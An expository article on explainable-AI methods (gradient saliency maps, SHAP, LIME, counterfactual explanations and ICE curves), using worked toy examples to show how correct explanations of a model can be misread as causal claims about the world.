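# Causal stories read into saliency maps and counterfactual explanations

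## What feature attributions, saliency maps and counterfactuals report

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that builds tools to describe how a model reaches a prediction. A modern model may combine thousands of inputs in ways nobody can follow by inspection, so the tools summarize the process as a score for each input, a picture with some regions highlighted, or a sentence about what would have changed the result. These outputs describe the model, but people often read them as explanations of why things happen in the world.

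For an experiment on lay people's causal beliefs, Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, wrote an explanation of an AI system's prediction that Tom earns under £30,000 a year. According to the explanation, the system would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant. This can be true of the software, if changing "no plant" to "plant" in Tom's record and running the model again flips the prediction. But getting a plant would not raise Tom's actual salary.

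A *model-level claim* is about how a model's output depends on its inputs, while a *world-level claim* is about what affects the real outcome, such as Tom's actual pay. Someone who mistakes a model-level claim for a world-level one gives the explanation a *causal reading*. As Tešić and Hahn point out, the usual way of building a model does not justify this reading. Developers fit a function f so that its predictions are close to the outcomes in the data, but this does not make f copy the process that produced the data. Some inputs may even be effects of the outcome; for example, people rent penthouses because they earn well.

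A made-up model helps with the definitions. It has two yes-or-no inputs and predicts salary in thousands of pounds:

f = 27 + 5 × degree + 3 × plant + 2 × degree × plant

Tom has neither, so the model predicts 27. With a plant he would get 30, with a degree 32, and with both 37.

### Scores for each input

A *feature attribution* scores each input by how much it contributed to one prediction. When the inputs are pixels or words, highlighting them according to their scores produces a *saliency map*.

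The simplest version uses gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked it out for image classifiers, starting from the easy case. If the score for "dog" were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but in the close neighbourhood of one image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are the derivatives of the class score S:

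w = ∂S/∂I, taken at I₀; saliency of a pixel = |w|

The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues shows how fast the network's score changes when each pixel changes slightly, ignoring whether the score rises or falls. For a colour image, they take the largest value across the colour channels. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for every pixel. They describe the bright pixels as the ones that need the least change to affect the score the most.

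A gradient map measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed to it. Suppose the score rises with evidence of a dog and then levels off. In a photograph with plenty of that evidence, the score is on the flat part, so the derivative is close to zero even for the pixels that raised the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), lists this saturation effect as the reason an input can change a prediction substantially and still get almost no saliency. Taking the absolute value of the gradient also removes its sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

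A bright patch in a saliency map does not trace the outline of an object. Simonyan and colleagues warned that a map might catch only the most distinctive part of the object, and they used a separate colour-based procedure to fill in the rest. They did expect the highlighted pixels to fall on the object, and they entered their maps in an object-localisation contest. Their method had a 46.4% error rate, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike theirs, was trained on object locations.

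*Shapley values* approach the problem as one of bookkeeping: how to divide a prediction among the inputs with nothing left over. The formula dates from 1953, when Lloyd Shapley used it to share out the winnings of a cooperative game. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned it into SHAP, which is now the common software. Begin with the prediction one would make knowing none of the inputs. Reveal the inputs one at a time and write down how far each one moves the prediction. The order makes a difference whenever inputs interact, so do this for every possible order and take the average. In symbols, the score of input i is

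φᵢ = Σ ( s! (d − s − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S and i) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here d is the number of inputs, s is the number in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The made-up model shows it in two lines. A colleague of Tom's has both a degree and a plant, so the model predicts 37, and the comparison case is someone with neither, at 27. Reveal the degree first and it adds 5, after which the plant adds 5. Reveal the plant first and it adds 3, after which the degree adds 7. The averages are 6 for the degree and 4 for the plant, and these sum to 10, which is exactly 37 − 27. That is the general rule:

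φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − baseline

Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy, and their baseline is the model's average prediction. They proved that only one set of scores satisfies it together with two further conditions: a missing input scores zero, and if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, the input's score does not fall. (Exact calculation needs a number of evaluations that doubles with every added input, so the software usually estimates.)

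The theorem is less reassuring than it looks because it takes v as given, and someone has to decide what "not knowing an input" means. One option is to fill the unknown inputs with values from a reference group, regardless of the known inputs. The other is to fill them with values that usually accompany the known ones. Under the second option, if most plant owners have degrees, learning that someone owns a plant raises the expected prediction partly because that person probably has a degree, and this increase is attributed in part to "plant". Sarpong and Commey note that the two options agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, which they seldom are in real data. The scores also depend on the baseline. If the colleague is compared with a person who has a degree but no plant, the degree's score drops to 0 and the plant's rises to 5, even though the model and the prediction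 are unchanged.

Shapley scores show which inputs pushed a prediction away from the baseline and by how much, but not what would happen if an input changed. Suppose a salary model's predictions peak for people who sleep seven hours. Someone who sleeps five hours and someone who sleeps nine may both get the same negative score for sleep, even though more sleep would raise the first person's prediction and lower the second's.

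LIME feeds the model many altered copies of one case and fits a weighted sum of the case's features to the outputs, counting the closest copies most. It reports the weight on each feature as that feature's score. These weights approximate the model's behaviour near that case and may be badly wrong further away.

### Changes to the input

The sentence about Tom's office plant is a *counterfactual explanation*: a statement of which input changes would have altered the prediction. The idea in its current form comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a paper on automated decisions and European data-protection law. Its template runs: the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values; had those variables had other values, with everything else constant, it would have returned p′. Many changes would do the job, so the method looks for the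 smallest. Given a case x and a target output y′, it searches for the altered case x′ that solves

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + distance(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the program keeps raising λ until the miss is small enough. The second term keeps x′ close to the original. The paper suggests, as a first choice for the distance, adding up the changes to all inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies in the data (its median absolute deviation). This sum tends to favour solutions that change only a few inputs, so the resulting explanations can be stated in short sentences.

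The formula has no term for what a person could usefully do. In the made-up model, with a target of 30 and both changes counted as equally far from Tom's actual record, the search picks the plant over the degree because the plant gives exactly 30 and the degree gives 32. For images, the smallest change that flips a classifier's output is often a scatter of pixel differences that people can barely see. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* acknowledges that the same mathematics produces the "adversarial" images that researchers use to fool classifiers. It concludes that x′ has to be a possible case as well as a close one.

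A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would produce a different output. It doesn't show which inputs mattered most, and the output may still depend on inputs it leaves unchanged. The 2017 paper gives an example from a model that predicts law students' grades, in which the counterfactuals for black students changed their race and those for white students did not. These changes show that the predictions for black students depended on race, but the predictions for white students may have depended on it too.

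An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve drops the search for a smallest change and shows the whole range. Hold one case fixed, vary a single input k across its possible values t, and plot the predictions:

ICE(t) = f(x with input k set to t)

ICE plots grew out of the partial dependence plot, which averages such curves over everyone in the data. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced them because the average can hide what happens in individual cases. In the made-up model, a plant adds 3 to the prediction for people without a degree and 5 for people with one. If half the staff have degrees, the averaged plot shows a rise of 4, although nobody's prediction rises by that amount. An ICE curve shows how one person's prediction responds to one input, but even a steep curve does not give that input's share of the current prediction.

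Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) compare these limits in *Explanation Navigator*. They showed people explanations of a credit model's score for an applicant called Alex and asked four questions about each one. The table shows which questions they judged each explanation could settle for a reader with no other information.

| Question about Alex's score | SHAP scores | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
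| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which inputs had the biggest impact on it? | yes | no | no |
| Did the current value of an input push it up or down? | yes | no | no |
| Would raising an input raise or lower it? | no | no | yes |
| What could Alex change to reach a given score? | no | yes | yes |

The last "yes" for ICE curves fully holds only when one input changes. When several change at once, the reader has to add up effects from separate curves, which gives the wrong total if the inputs interact. Tom's curves show an increase of 3 for a plant and 5 for a degree, which would bring his prediction to 35, but the model predicts 37 for both together.

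Xuan and colleagues call an explanation *leaky* when it hides details that readers need to interpret it correctly. The term comes from software engineering, where an abstraction "leaks" if programmers must understand the details it was supposed to hide. A SHAP chart is leaky in this sense. It shows a negative bar for sleep, and readers must know how the software computed that bar to see that it doesn't imply more sleep would help.

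### Inputs to a model and things in the world

All four of Alex's questions are about the credit model's score. Whether Alex would repay the money is a question about the world, and answering such questions requires distinguishing between observing and intervening.

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Suppose that seniority raises pay, and that senior staff also get the offices with windowsills, where they can keep plants. The graph has an arrow from seniority to salary and another from seniority to plant ownership, but none between plant ownership and salary. Suppose also that half the staff are senior and earn £40,000, while the other half earn £25,000, and that four in five senior people keep a plant, compared with one in five junior people. Someone who only observes this office would see that plant owners earn £37,000 on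 average and everyone else £28,000.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the usual notation, do(X = x). Giving every employee a plant is written do(plant = yes), and it removes the arrow from seniority to plant, because having a plant no longer depends on seniority. Average pay is £32,500 whether every employee is given a plant or all the plants are taken away.

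E(salary | plant = yes) − E(salary | plant = no) = £9,000

E(salary | do(plant = yes)) − E(salary | do(plant = no)) = £0

A model that has data on the plants but not on anyone's rank predicts better when it uses the plants. The explanation correctly reports that the model uses them, and the £9,000 is real, but Tom can't get it.

The confusion is easy to fall into because typing "plant = yes" into the model is an intervention, but only on the software. Counterfactuals, ICE curves and the version of the Shapley value that forces the unknown inputs all work this way, and they support valid causal claims about the program. Sarpong and Commey hold that attributions count as causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, assumptions that authors rarely state and that hold even less often. Some researchers have proposed Shapley values that take a causal graph into account. *Counterfactual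 Explanations without Opening the Black Box* is inconsistent on this point. It says it does not rely on knowledge of the world's causal structure, but a paragraph later it describes counterfactuals that change several variables as possible futures brought about by changes in a person's circumstances. Without a causal graph, one cannot tell which futures those changes would bring about.

### Stories, faithfulness and reliance

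Readers can see a cause in a single input, but explanations usually list several inputs, and readers are then also tempted to connect them in a story. Suppose a tool reports that Tom's short sleep, cheap haircut and bare desk all lowered his predicted salary. The report contains only three numbers about a model, but it is hard not to picture a man who has let himself go and whose boss has noticed. The reader has supplied the link between sleep and grooming, the boss, and the boss's opinion.

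*Narrative bias* is the tendency to join separate facts into a causal story and to believe the story because it is coherent. Nassim Nicholas Taleb introduced the older term, "narrative fallacy", in *The Black Swan* (2007) to describe how people struggle to look at a series of facts without adding an explanation. Daniel Kahneman credited Taleb in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) and connected the idea to his own argument that people's confidence depends more on how coherent a story is than on how much evidence supports it. Neither was writing about tools that explain AI predictions, so applied to those tools, the idea is a hypothesis about how people will read them.

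Researchers who evaluate explanations use the term *faithfulness* for how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) want developers to check faithfulness before anything else, though they concede that a precise definition remains elusive. They treat gradient-based methods as faithful by design because these methods only evaluate a formula, whereas a counterfactual search may fail to find its target. This reasoning seems hasty, because a program can evaluate a formula correctly and still produce a picture that has little to do with the model. Sarpong and Commey report a well-known test of guided backpropagation, a relative of the gradient map, in which experimenters replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and the maps looked much the same.

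*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The office plant explanation is faithful by stipulation but implausible, so Tom will probably laugh it off. An explanation based on expensive clothes, which Tešić and Hahn also list as a likely effect of high pay, would be more likely to mislead him. A model could properly use expensive clothes to predict salary, and a faithful explanation would then show Tom that better clothes would have raised his predicted salary. Many people already believe that dressing better helps them get better jobs, so the explanation would be plausible as well as faithful, and it could still lead Tom to buy clothes that wouldn't raise his pay.

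*Overreliance* means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. It is a behavior, and people can show it whether or not they hold false beliefs about causes. A loan officer might wrongly think that a feature score shows why borrowers default, yet still overrule the model when its recommendation is bad. Another might have no opinion about causes and accept every recommendation. An experiment on either overreliance or causal beliefs therefore doesn't settle questions about the other.

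Researchers have drawn three conclusions from the gap between models and the world. The first is that explanations such as Tom's create false causal beliefs, so the tools themselves do harm when people read them in the natural way. The second is that people understand things through causal narratives, so they make up their own when an explanation lacks one. The third is that the fault lies in what goes into the tools, and that explanations should be built on causal graphs and domain knowledge from the start.

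## Why a correct explanation of a model can misstate causes in the world

All three conclusions assume that an explanation can be right about a model and still mislead people about the world. A made-up medical example with two inputs shows how. Its model never makes a mistake and its explanations are exact, so neither model error nor approximation can explain why people are misled.

### Infection, exercise and a blood marker

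Let Y be the severity of a patient's infection and C the amount the patient exercised before a blood test. Both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent, because exercise neither causes nor prevents this infection. The test measures a blood marker G, which rises with both:

G = Y + C

The causal graph has one arrow from infection to the marker and another from exercise to the marker. The hospital knows G and C and wants to predict Y. The best possible model is

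f = G − C

because subtracting the exercise leaves exactly the infection. A patient with G = 3 and C = 1 gets a score of 2, which is also the true severity.

To split this score into Shapley values, we need the expected score when we know neither input, only one, or both. For *marginal* Shapley values, we fill in an unknown input with values from all patients, while for *conditional* ones we use only patients who have the same value of the known input.

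| Known | Expected score, marginal | Expected score, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| G = 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C = 1 | −1 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

In the marginal column, average exercise is 0, so knowing only the marker gives 3 − 0. The average marker is also 0, so knowing only the exercise gives 0 − 1. In the conditional column, infection and exercise each contribute half of the marker on average in patients with a marker of 3, which gives 3 − 1.5. Patients with C = 1 have an average marker of 1, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. This is the correct result because exercise alone carries no information about infection.

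Averaging each input's effect over the two orders gives the scores:

Marginal: G = ½(3 − 0) + ½(2 − (−1)) = 3, and C = ½(−1 − 0) + ½(2 − 3) = −1

Conditional: G = ½(1.5 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 1.75, and C = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.5) = 0.25

Both pairs add up to 2. On a causal reading, the marginal scores mean that exercise protected this patient from infection, while the conditional scores mean that it made the infection slightly worse. Exercise did neither. (The 0.25 is positive because a marker of 3 would lead us to expect 1.5 units of exercise. This patient did only 1, so infection has to account for more of the marker.)

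Suppose a doctor gives the patient a drug that lowers the marker from 3 to 2 and does nothing else. The score falls to 1 but the infection stays at 2, so the previously perfect model is now wrong. The counterfactual explanation "had the marker been 2, the score would have been 1" is still true, and other patients with a marker of 2 and the same exercise do have an infection of 1. The explanation is wrong only if it is read as a prediction that lowering this patient's marker would reduce the infection.

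If we set exercise to C = 2 in the model and leave the marker G at 3, the score drops from 2 to 1, so the ICE curve for exercise slopes down. But if the patient had actually exercised one unit more, the marker would have risen to 4 and the score would have stayed at 4 − 2 = 2. The curve correctly shows how the score responds to a change in the exercise input alone, but not how it would respond if the patient exercised more, let alone how the infection would.

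### Which Shapley value describes the model

The marginal and conditional scores can't both measure how much each input contributed to the output. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal scores, rather than the conditional ones, describe the model. Its main example is the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁. When both inputs are 1, the conditional method gives x₂ a score of 0.25, because learning x₂ reveals x₁, while the marginal method gives it 0. A non-zero conditional score therefore doesn't imply that the model uses the input.

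Their explanation of this relies on separating a real feature of a person from the number someone enters into the program. Setting the number by hand leaves the other entries with their usual joint distribution:

E[output | do(some inputs = their values)] = average of f over the other inputs, without conditioning

The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. To use it, we need to know only that a program's inputs cause its output, not how exercise and blood markers work. Janzing and colleagues add that Lundberg and Lee got this backwards in their theory of SHAP, defining the scores conditionally and then using marginal ones as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal scores were already correct, and that researchers who tried to improve the approximation made it worse.

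They also ran experiments with linear models, taking an input's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. The marginal scores came closer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because for a linear model the marginal Shapley value equals that quantity, so the choice of benchmark determined the result. The case rests mainly on the argument about the ignored input.

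Marginal scores require running the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0, where no training case constrains the model's output. Conditional scores stay within realistic cases, but Sarpong and Commey note that they require estimating how all the inputs vary together.

The vocabulary here is a trap. Many researchers call the marginal version "interventional", and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that this label refers to explaining the algorithm while ignoring causal relations between features in the real world. (The paper proposes a different score that uses those relations.)

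Even claims about the model are harder to establish when an explanation uses concepts instead of raw inputs. A classifier that takes X-ray pixels has no separate input for "enlarged heart", so we can only compare images with and without one. The two groups of patients may also differ in age and many other ways. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that existing methods assume no unmeasured factor confounds the features and the model's predictions, and that this assumption fails for such high-level features.

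### How the causal reading fails

The blood marker is an effect of the infection, and effects are often the best predictors available. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives an everyday example. Suppose hours of study determine a student's grade. A teacher can then estimate the hours from the grade, perhaps quite accurately, but adding points to the grade won't change how long the student studied.

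Exercise is in the model for another reason, which is that it helps remove irrelevant variation from the marker. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor*. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test against the doctor's instructions. In their simulation, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Large breakfasts then get negative Shapley values because the food explains the high glucose, which leaves less reason to suspect diabetes. The negative values do not mean that large breakfasts protect people from diabetes.

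The mechanism is *collider bias*, in which two independent causes become associated once we hold their common effect fixed. Among patients with a marker of exactly 3, each extra unit of exercise goes with one less unit of infection, although exercise and infection are unrelated among patients in general. Martin and Haufe think it implausible that any method using only the data and the model could remove this bias, because data alone generally don't reveal the direction of causation. Their own remedy also uses a causal graph.

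The office plant example shows *confounding*, because seniority affects both plants and pay. An unrecorded variable can also mislead when it lies between the cause and the outcome. Zhao and Hastie describe a project to predict deaths from pneumonia, in which an algorithm learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital's policy was to admit them directly to intensive care, where they got better treatment. In a sense the causal reading was correct, since under that policy having asthma did get people better care. But a hospital that relied on the model to send asthma patients home would have removed the care that kept them alive.

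Correlated inputs can lead a correct explanation to misstate causes even when every causal arrow points from inputs to outcome. Take x₁ and its perfect copy x₂ again, and suppose that only x₁ affects the outcome. The models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 predict equally well, so nothing in the data favours the first, which is the only one that matches the causes. Marginal Shapley values describe each model correctly, giving all the credit to x₁ in the first, all of it to x₂ in the second, and half to each in the third.

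Many models predict about equally well while using the inputs differently. Researchers call this the *Rashomon effect*, after the film whose witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. It can occur even when the inputs aren't perfect copies of each other. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression and a random forest on simulated car-insurance data in which a claim's cost had three direct causes: damage to the car, its value and theft. Both models were 98.6% accurate. The researchers then ranked inputs by how much switching each one on or off changed the prediction. The logistic regression's top six inputs all belonged to the true direct causes, but the random forest's top five included two categories of accident severity, which was not a direct cause.

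### When the causal reading is sound

Sometimes the causal reading is right, and Zhao and Hastie show when by comparing two formulas. The first is the partial dependence plot, the average of everyone's ICE curves. The second is Pearl's *back-door adjustment*, which computes the effect of an intervention from data that nobody collected by experiment:

Partial dependence at x = average over c of g(x, c)

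E[Y | do(X = x)] = average over c of E[Y | X = x, C = c]

Here g is the model and C stands for the other inputs. A good model's prediction g(x, c) is close to E[Y | X = x, C = c], so the two formulas compute the same thing. But the second formula is valid only if the other inputs meet Pearl's *back-door criterion*. This requires that none of these inputs is a direct or indirect effect of X, and that together they block every "back-door" path, which is a path between X and Y that starts with an arrow *into* X, such as one through a common cause.

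Zhao and Hastie therefore ask for a model that predicts well, enough domain knowledge to justify the back-door criterion, and a suitable plot. The infection model meets the first requirement perfectly but fails the second for both inputs. When we vary exercise, we hold the marker fixed, although it is an effect of exercise. When we vary the marker, the arrow from infection into the marker is a back-door path that nothing can block. The office model fails because nobody recorded seniority. With seniority as an input, a good model's predictions would not depend on plants.

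Zhao and Hastie's application to house prices in 506 areas around Boston shows how much judgement reading a plot causally takes. To read the plot for air pollution this way, they assume that pollution doesn't affect any of the other inputs (crime, rooms per house, distance to jobs and so on) and that these inputs block every back-door path. The first assumption seems reasonable, but the second is much harder to defend. The curves suggest that pollution barely matters to prices up to a certain level, after which prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal.

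In the same data, areas farther from the employment centres have higher house prices, but in the ICE plot, which holds everything else fixed, greater distance lowers the predicted price, mainly very close to the city. Both patterns can be causal. Moving outward may bring less crime, which raises prices, while a longer journey to work lowers them. In that case, the raw comparison shows the *total effect* of distance, while the ICE plot shows only the *direct effect*, which doesn't pass through crime or the other variables. Someone deciding where to build wants the total effect, and would get its sign wrong by relying on the ICE plot, even though the plot is correct.

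Cheng and colleagues ask when a model reveals direct causes, and try to manage without a full causal graph. They consider yes-or-no inputs and measure

average over all cases of [ prediction with the input set to 1 − prediction with it set to 0 ]

leaving the other inputs as they are. They prove that this average is non-zero exactly for the direct causes of Y, under four conditions: the model reproduces the probabilities in the data precisely, the data's statistical dependencies match the causal graph, no relevant variable is missing, and no input is an effect of the outcome. (The "exactly" is a little generous, because an input that raises the outcome for some people and lowers it for others can average out to zero.)

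They then relax the condition about missing variables. If the inputs include a cause or an effect of a hidden direct cause, that variable also gets a non-zero score, as do some false positives. If the inputs include neither, they advise against any causal reading. In simulations, their consistency measure was roughly 84% to 99% in the first case and 69% to 86% in the second.

These percentages are less reassuring for two reasons. First, the formula for consistency, as printed, can't produce a value below 100%. The intended formula is probably the share of true causes that the method finds, but that ignores false causes, which are the main worry here. Second, the method counts stand-ins for causes as successes. Seniority is a hidden direct cause of pay, and an office plant is an observed effect of seniority, so the method accepts the plant as a proper substitute. That may be good enough for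 judging whether a model is sensible, but it doesn't help Tom get a raise.

Meeting the condition about effects can also make a model predict less accurately. In the infection example, the hospital would have to drop the blood marker. The remaining model would correctly show that exercise has no effect on infection, but it would give every patient the same score.

### How often researchers make causal and other world-level claims

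Experts also mistake explanations of a model for evidence about the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME substantively. People and a language model each coded the papers, and the researchers resolved the disagreements. Nearly all the papers (97.8%) ranked inputs by importance, and 75.4% reported the direction of inputs' effects. Neither is a mistake if the statement is about the model. But 42.5% of the papers used the explanations as evidence about the real outcome, for example to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction or which smartphone features customers prefer.

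The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals. These percentages imply that about 9 of those papers made such claims, compared with about 68 of the other 125 (54%). Peer review at the top journals may filter these claims out, or the researchers who publish there may be more careful to begin with, but we can't tell which from the review.

Wang and colleagues' 42.5% covers any statement about how inputs relate to the real outcome, not only causal claims. Some of their typical examples are plainly causal, such as a claim that a variable has a "facilitative effect" or a recommendation to choose features because they have positive effects. Others say only that people with high scores on a feature are more likely to have the outcome, which could be a claim about correlation.

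To test how far such claims can be trusted, the researchers built 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each and computed the outcomes from known formulas, which included plain terms, squared terms and products of two inputs. The datasets covered every combination of three levels of four factors: the number of inputs, the strength of their correlation, the number of squared terms and the number of products. For each dataset, the researchers searched several families of models, kept the best one, and compared its explanations with the formula in two ways.

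*Direction alignment* measures how often an explanation gets the sign of an effect right. Each check raises or lowers one input, keeps the others fixed, and tests whether that input's SHAP value moves in the same direction as the true outcome. The score is the share of checks in which the two agree, with an allowance for cases where the true change is negligible. For LIME, the sign of the weight replaces the change in SHAP value.

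*Strength alignment* compares two rankings of the inputs by importance, one from explaining the model and one from applying the same tool to the true formula:

strength = 1 − 6 × Σ(difference in rank)² / (d(d² − 1))

where d is the number of inputs. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings about 0 and reversed ones −1.

On average the explanations did well on both measures, and SHAP did better than LIME. But for some datasets SHAP's strength alignment dropped to about 0.5, which means it ranked important inputs badly. LIME's direction alignment also dropped to about 0.5, which is no better than chance on that measure. A researcher with one real dataset and no known formula can't tell whether it is one of those where the explanations do badly.

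More accurate models had better-aligned explanations. A five-percentage-point increase in test accuracy went with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction alignment. But high accuracy did not guarantee alignment. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of each other, and ranked the inputs by SHAP for each model. In one dataset with 20 inputs, the same input ranked first for one model and eleventh for another. Gaps this large were not typical, and an input's rank varied on average by about a tenth of the number of inputs. Of the properties of the data, correlation between inputs harmed the explanations most.

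These simulations favor the causal reading because the researchers computed every outcome from the recorded inputs. No input could be an effect of the outcome, and no unrecorded common cause could link the two, which ruled out cases like the blood marker and the office plant. The good average results therefore show that explanations often recover the right formula when the inputs are all genuine causes, and the worst results show that they sometimes fail even then. Neither result measures how often the causal reading is right for hospital or payroll records, where there is good reason to expect it to be right less often.

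### What agreement between models can detect

If equally accurate models can support different causal stories, perhaps a researcher should train several and trust a story only when the models agree. Wang and colleagues tested this on their simulated datasets. They measured how similarly the ten best models ranked the inputs and how often those models made the same predictions, then correlated each measure with alignment.

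| Tool and type of agreement | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, similar rankings | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP, same predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| LIME, similar rankings | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LIME, same predictions | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Agreement on rankings is a good indication that the ranking is right, but a much weaker indication that an effect has the right sign. Someone who plans to act on the explanation usually needs to know the sign. Averaging the explanations of all ten models improved SHAP's direction alignment somewhat, but some cases of very poor alignment remained.

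The infection example shows the limit of this check. Any model that predicts infection almost perfectly has to come close to computing G − C, so ten such models would agree almost completely, and a causal reading of all ten would be wrong. Disagreement shows that the data leave several formulas open, but when only one formula remains, agreement can't show that it infers a cause from its effect. Wang and colleagues say that agreement is no guarantee and treat low agreement as the useful signal.

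Agreement between several explanation *methods* applied to a single model is even weaker evidence, because the methods can agree with one another and still be wrong about the model itself. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP and two other attribution methods on features extracted from inside a neural network. In one part of the network, the methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly to the effects of intervening on the features.

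### Proposing hypotheses and testing them

Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use explanations to propose hypotheses about the world, and other methods to confirm them. Zhao and Hastie had earlier argued much the same, that plots of a model can suggest causal hypotheses, which a more carefully designed study should then verify. This is a sensible rule for research, and it has worked. In one project that Wang and colleagues cite, a team used SHAP to find which production settings were associated with faulty semiconductors and then tried out the resulting changes in the factory.

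Whether the advice works depends heavily on what counts as confirmation. Wang and colleagues list regression among the suitable methods, alongside causal inference techniques and experiments. But regressing infection on the marker and exercise gives coefficients of exactly 1 and −1, the same as in the model, so the regression would "confirm" with no error at all that exercise protects against infection. A regression helps only if someone has first worked out which variables to include, and that takes causal knowledge that the explanation didn't provide.

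They also approve of a study that ranked predictors with SHAP and then checked the ranking against existing theory. Cheng and colleagues suggest that experts choose between equally accurate models by asking which one's apparent causes fit what they already know. Such checks can catch absurdities like the protective pancakes, but they would miss a false cause that sounds right and count against a true one that nobody had thought of.

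Explanations are also a biased source of hypotheses about causes. They can include only recorded variables, and they give more weight to those that predict well, which include symptoms, test results and other effects of the outcome. In the infection example, both suggested causes are wrong, and the actual cause isn't listed. A trial that lowered the marker in a randomly chosen half of the patients would show that the marker doesn't cause the illness, because the treated patients' scores would fall but they would be just as ill as the others.

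## The view that counterfactuals and feature scores create false causal beliefs

A blood marker can predict an infection without causing it, so a correct explanation of the prediction can suggest the wrong treatment if it is read causally. Tešić and Hahn argue that lay people make this mistake and that counterfactual explanations lead them into it. People ordinarily use counterfactuals to talk about causes, as in "if you had set the alarm, we wouldn't have missed the train". Most AI systems learn only associations, so when a tool states those associations as counterfactuals, people are likely to take them as claims about causes and form false beliefs about how the world works.

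On this view, users can form false causal beliefs even when the tool works as designed and they read carefully. Feature scores raise a similar concern because charts of them also use causal language, such as saying that an input "pushed" a prediction down or "contributed" to it. But the psychological argument and most of the evidence are about counterfactuals.

### From "if only" to "because"

Tešić and Hahn illustrate the link between counterfactuals and causal judgments with a case from McCloy and Byrne's (2002) *Semifactual “even if” thinking*. A runner with a sprained ankle takes a painkiller that has fatigue as a side effect, and she loses her race. People who know of another painkiller without side effects say that the one she took caused her to lose. People who know only of an alternative that is just as tiring see the painkiller as less of a cause. She takes the same drug and loses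 in both versions, so people's judgments about the cause depend on what would have happened if she had taken the other drug.

The wording of a thought can have a similar effect. Suppose Philip eats a chocolate ice-cream sundae and has an allergic reaction. McCloy and Byrne found that "if only" thoughts, such as "if only Philip had not chosen the sundae, he would not have had the reaction", lead people to see the choice as more of a cause. "Even if" thoughts, such as "even if Philip had not chosen the sundae, he would still have had the reaction", lead people to see it as less of a cause. An earlier experiment, *Thinking about What Might Have Been*, found that "even if" thoughts lower causal judgments compared with no such thoughts.

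A likely reason is that a counterfactual makes people consider two possibilities together. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites eye-tracking research in which people looked at one picture when they heard a causal statement but at several when they heard a counterfactual. Comparing what happened with what would have happened is also a natural way to judge a cause.

The effect is not automatic, though. People asked to complete an "if only" sentence about a case did not give one candidate cause higher ratings than people who had no such task. This null result is hard to interpret because people could complete the sentence with any event, while the rating concerned one specific event. A counterfactual explanation from an AI tool names the event, so people don't have that choice.

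This research gives good reason to think that counterfactuals make people think about causes, but it doesn't show that people will confuse Tom's predicted salary with his actual one. Someone who hears a causal claim in the sentence about Tom's office plant is right, because the plant entry does affect the prediction. The mistake comes if the reader then extends the claim to Tom's actual pay. The painkiller case has no such step, because losing the race is the outcome itself, not a prediction of it.

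A false belief of this kind might also go unnoticed because of the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand how something works much better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil documented it in 2002 with devices such as zippers, cylinder locks and helicopters. People first rated their understanding of a device fairly highly. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain step by step how it worked, and fell further after a diagnostic question, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forward.

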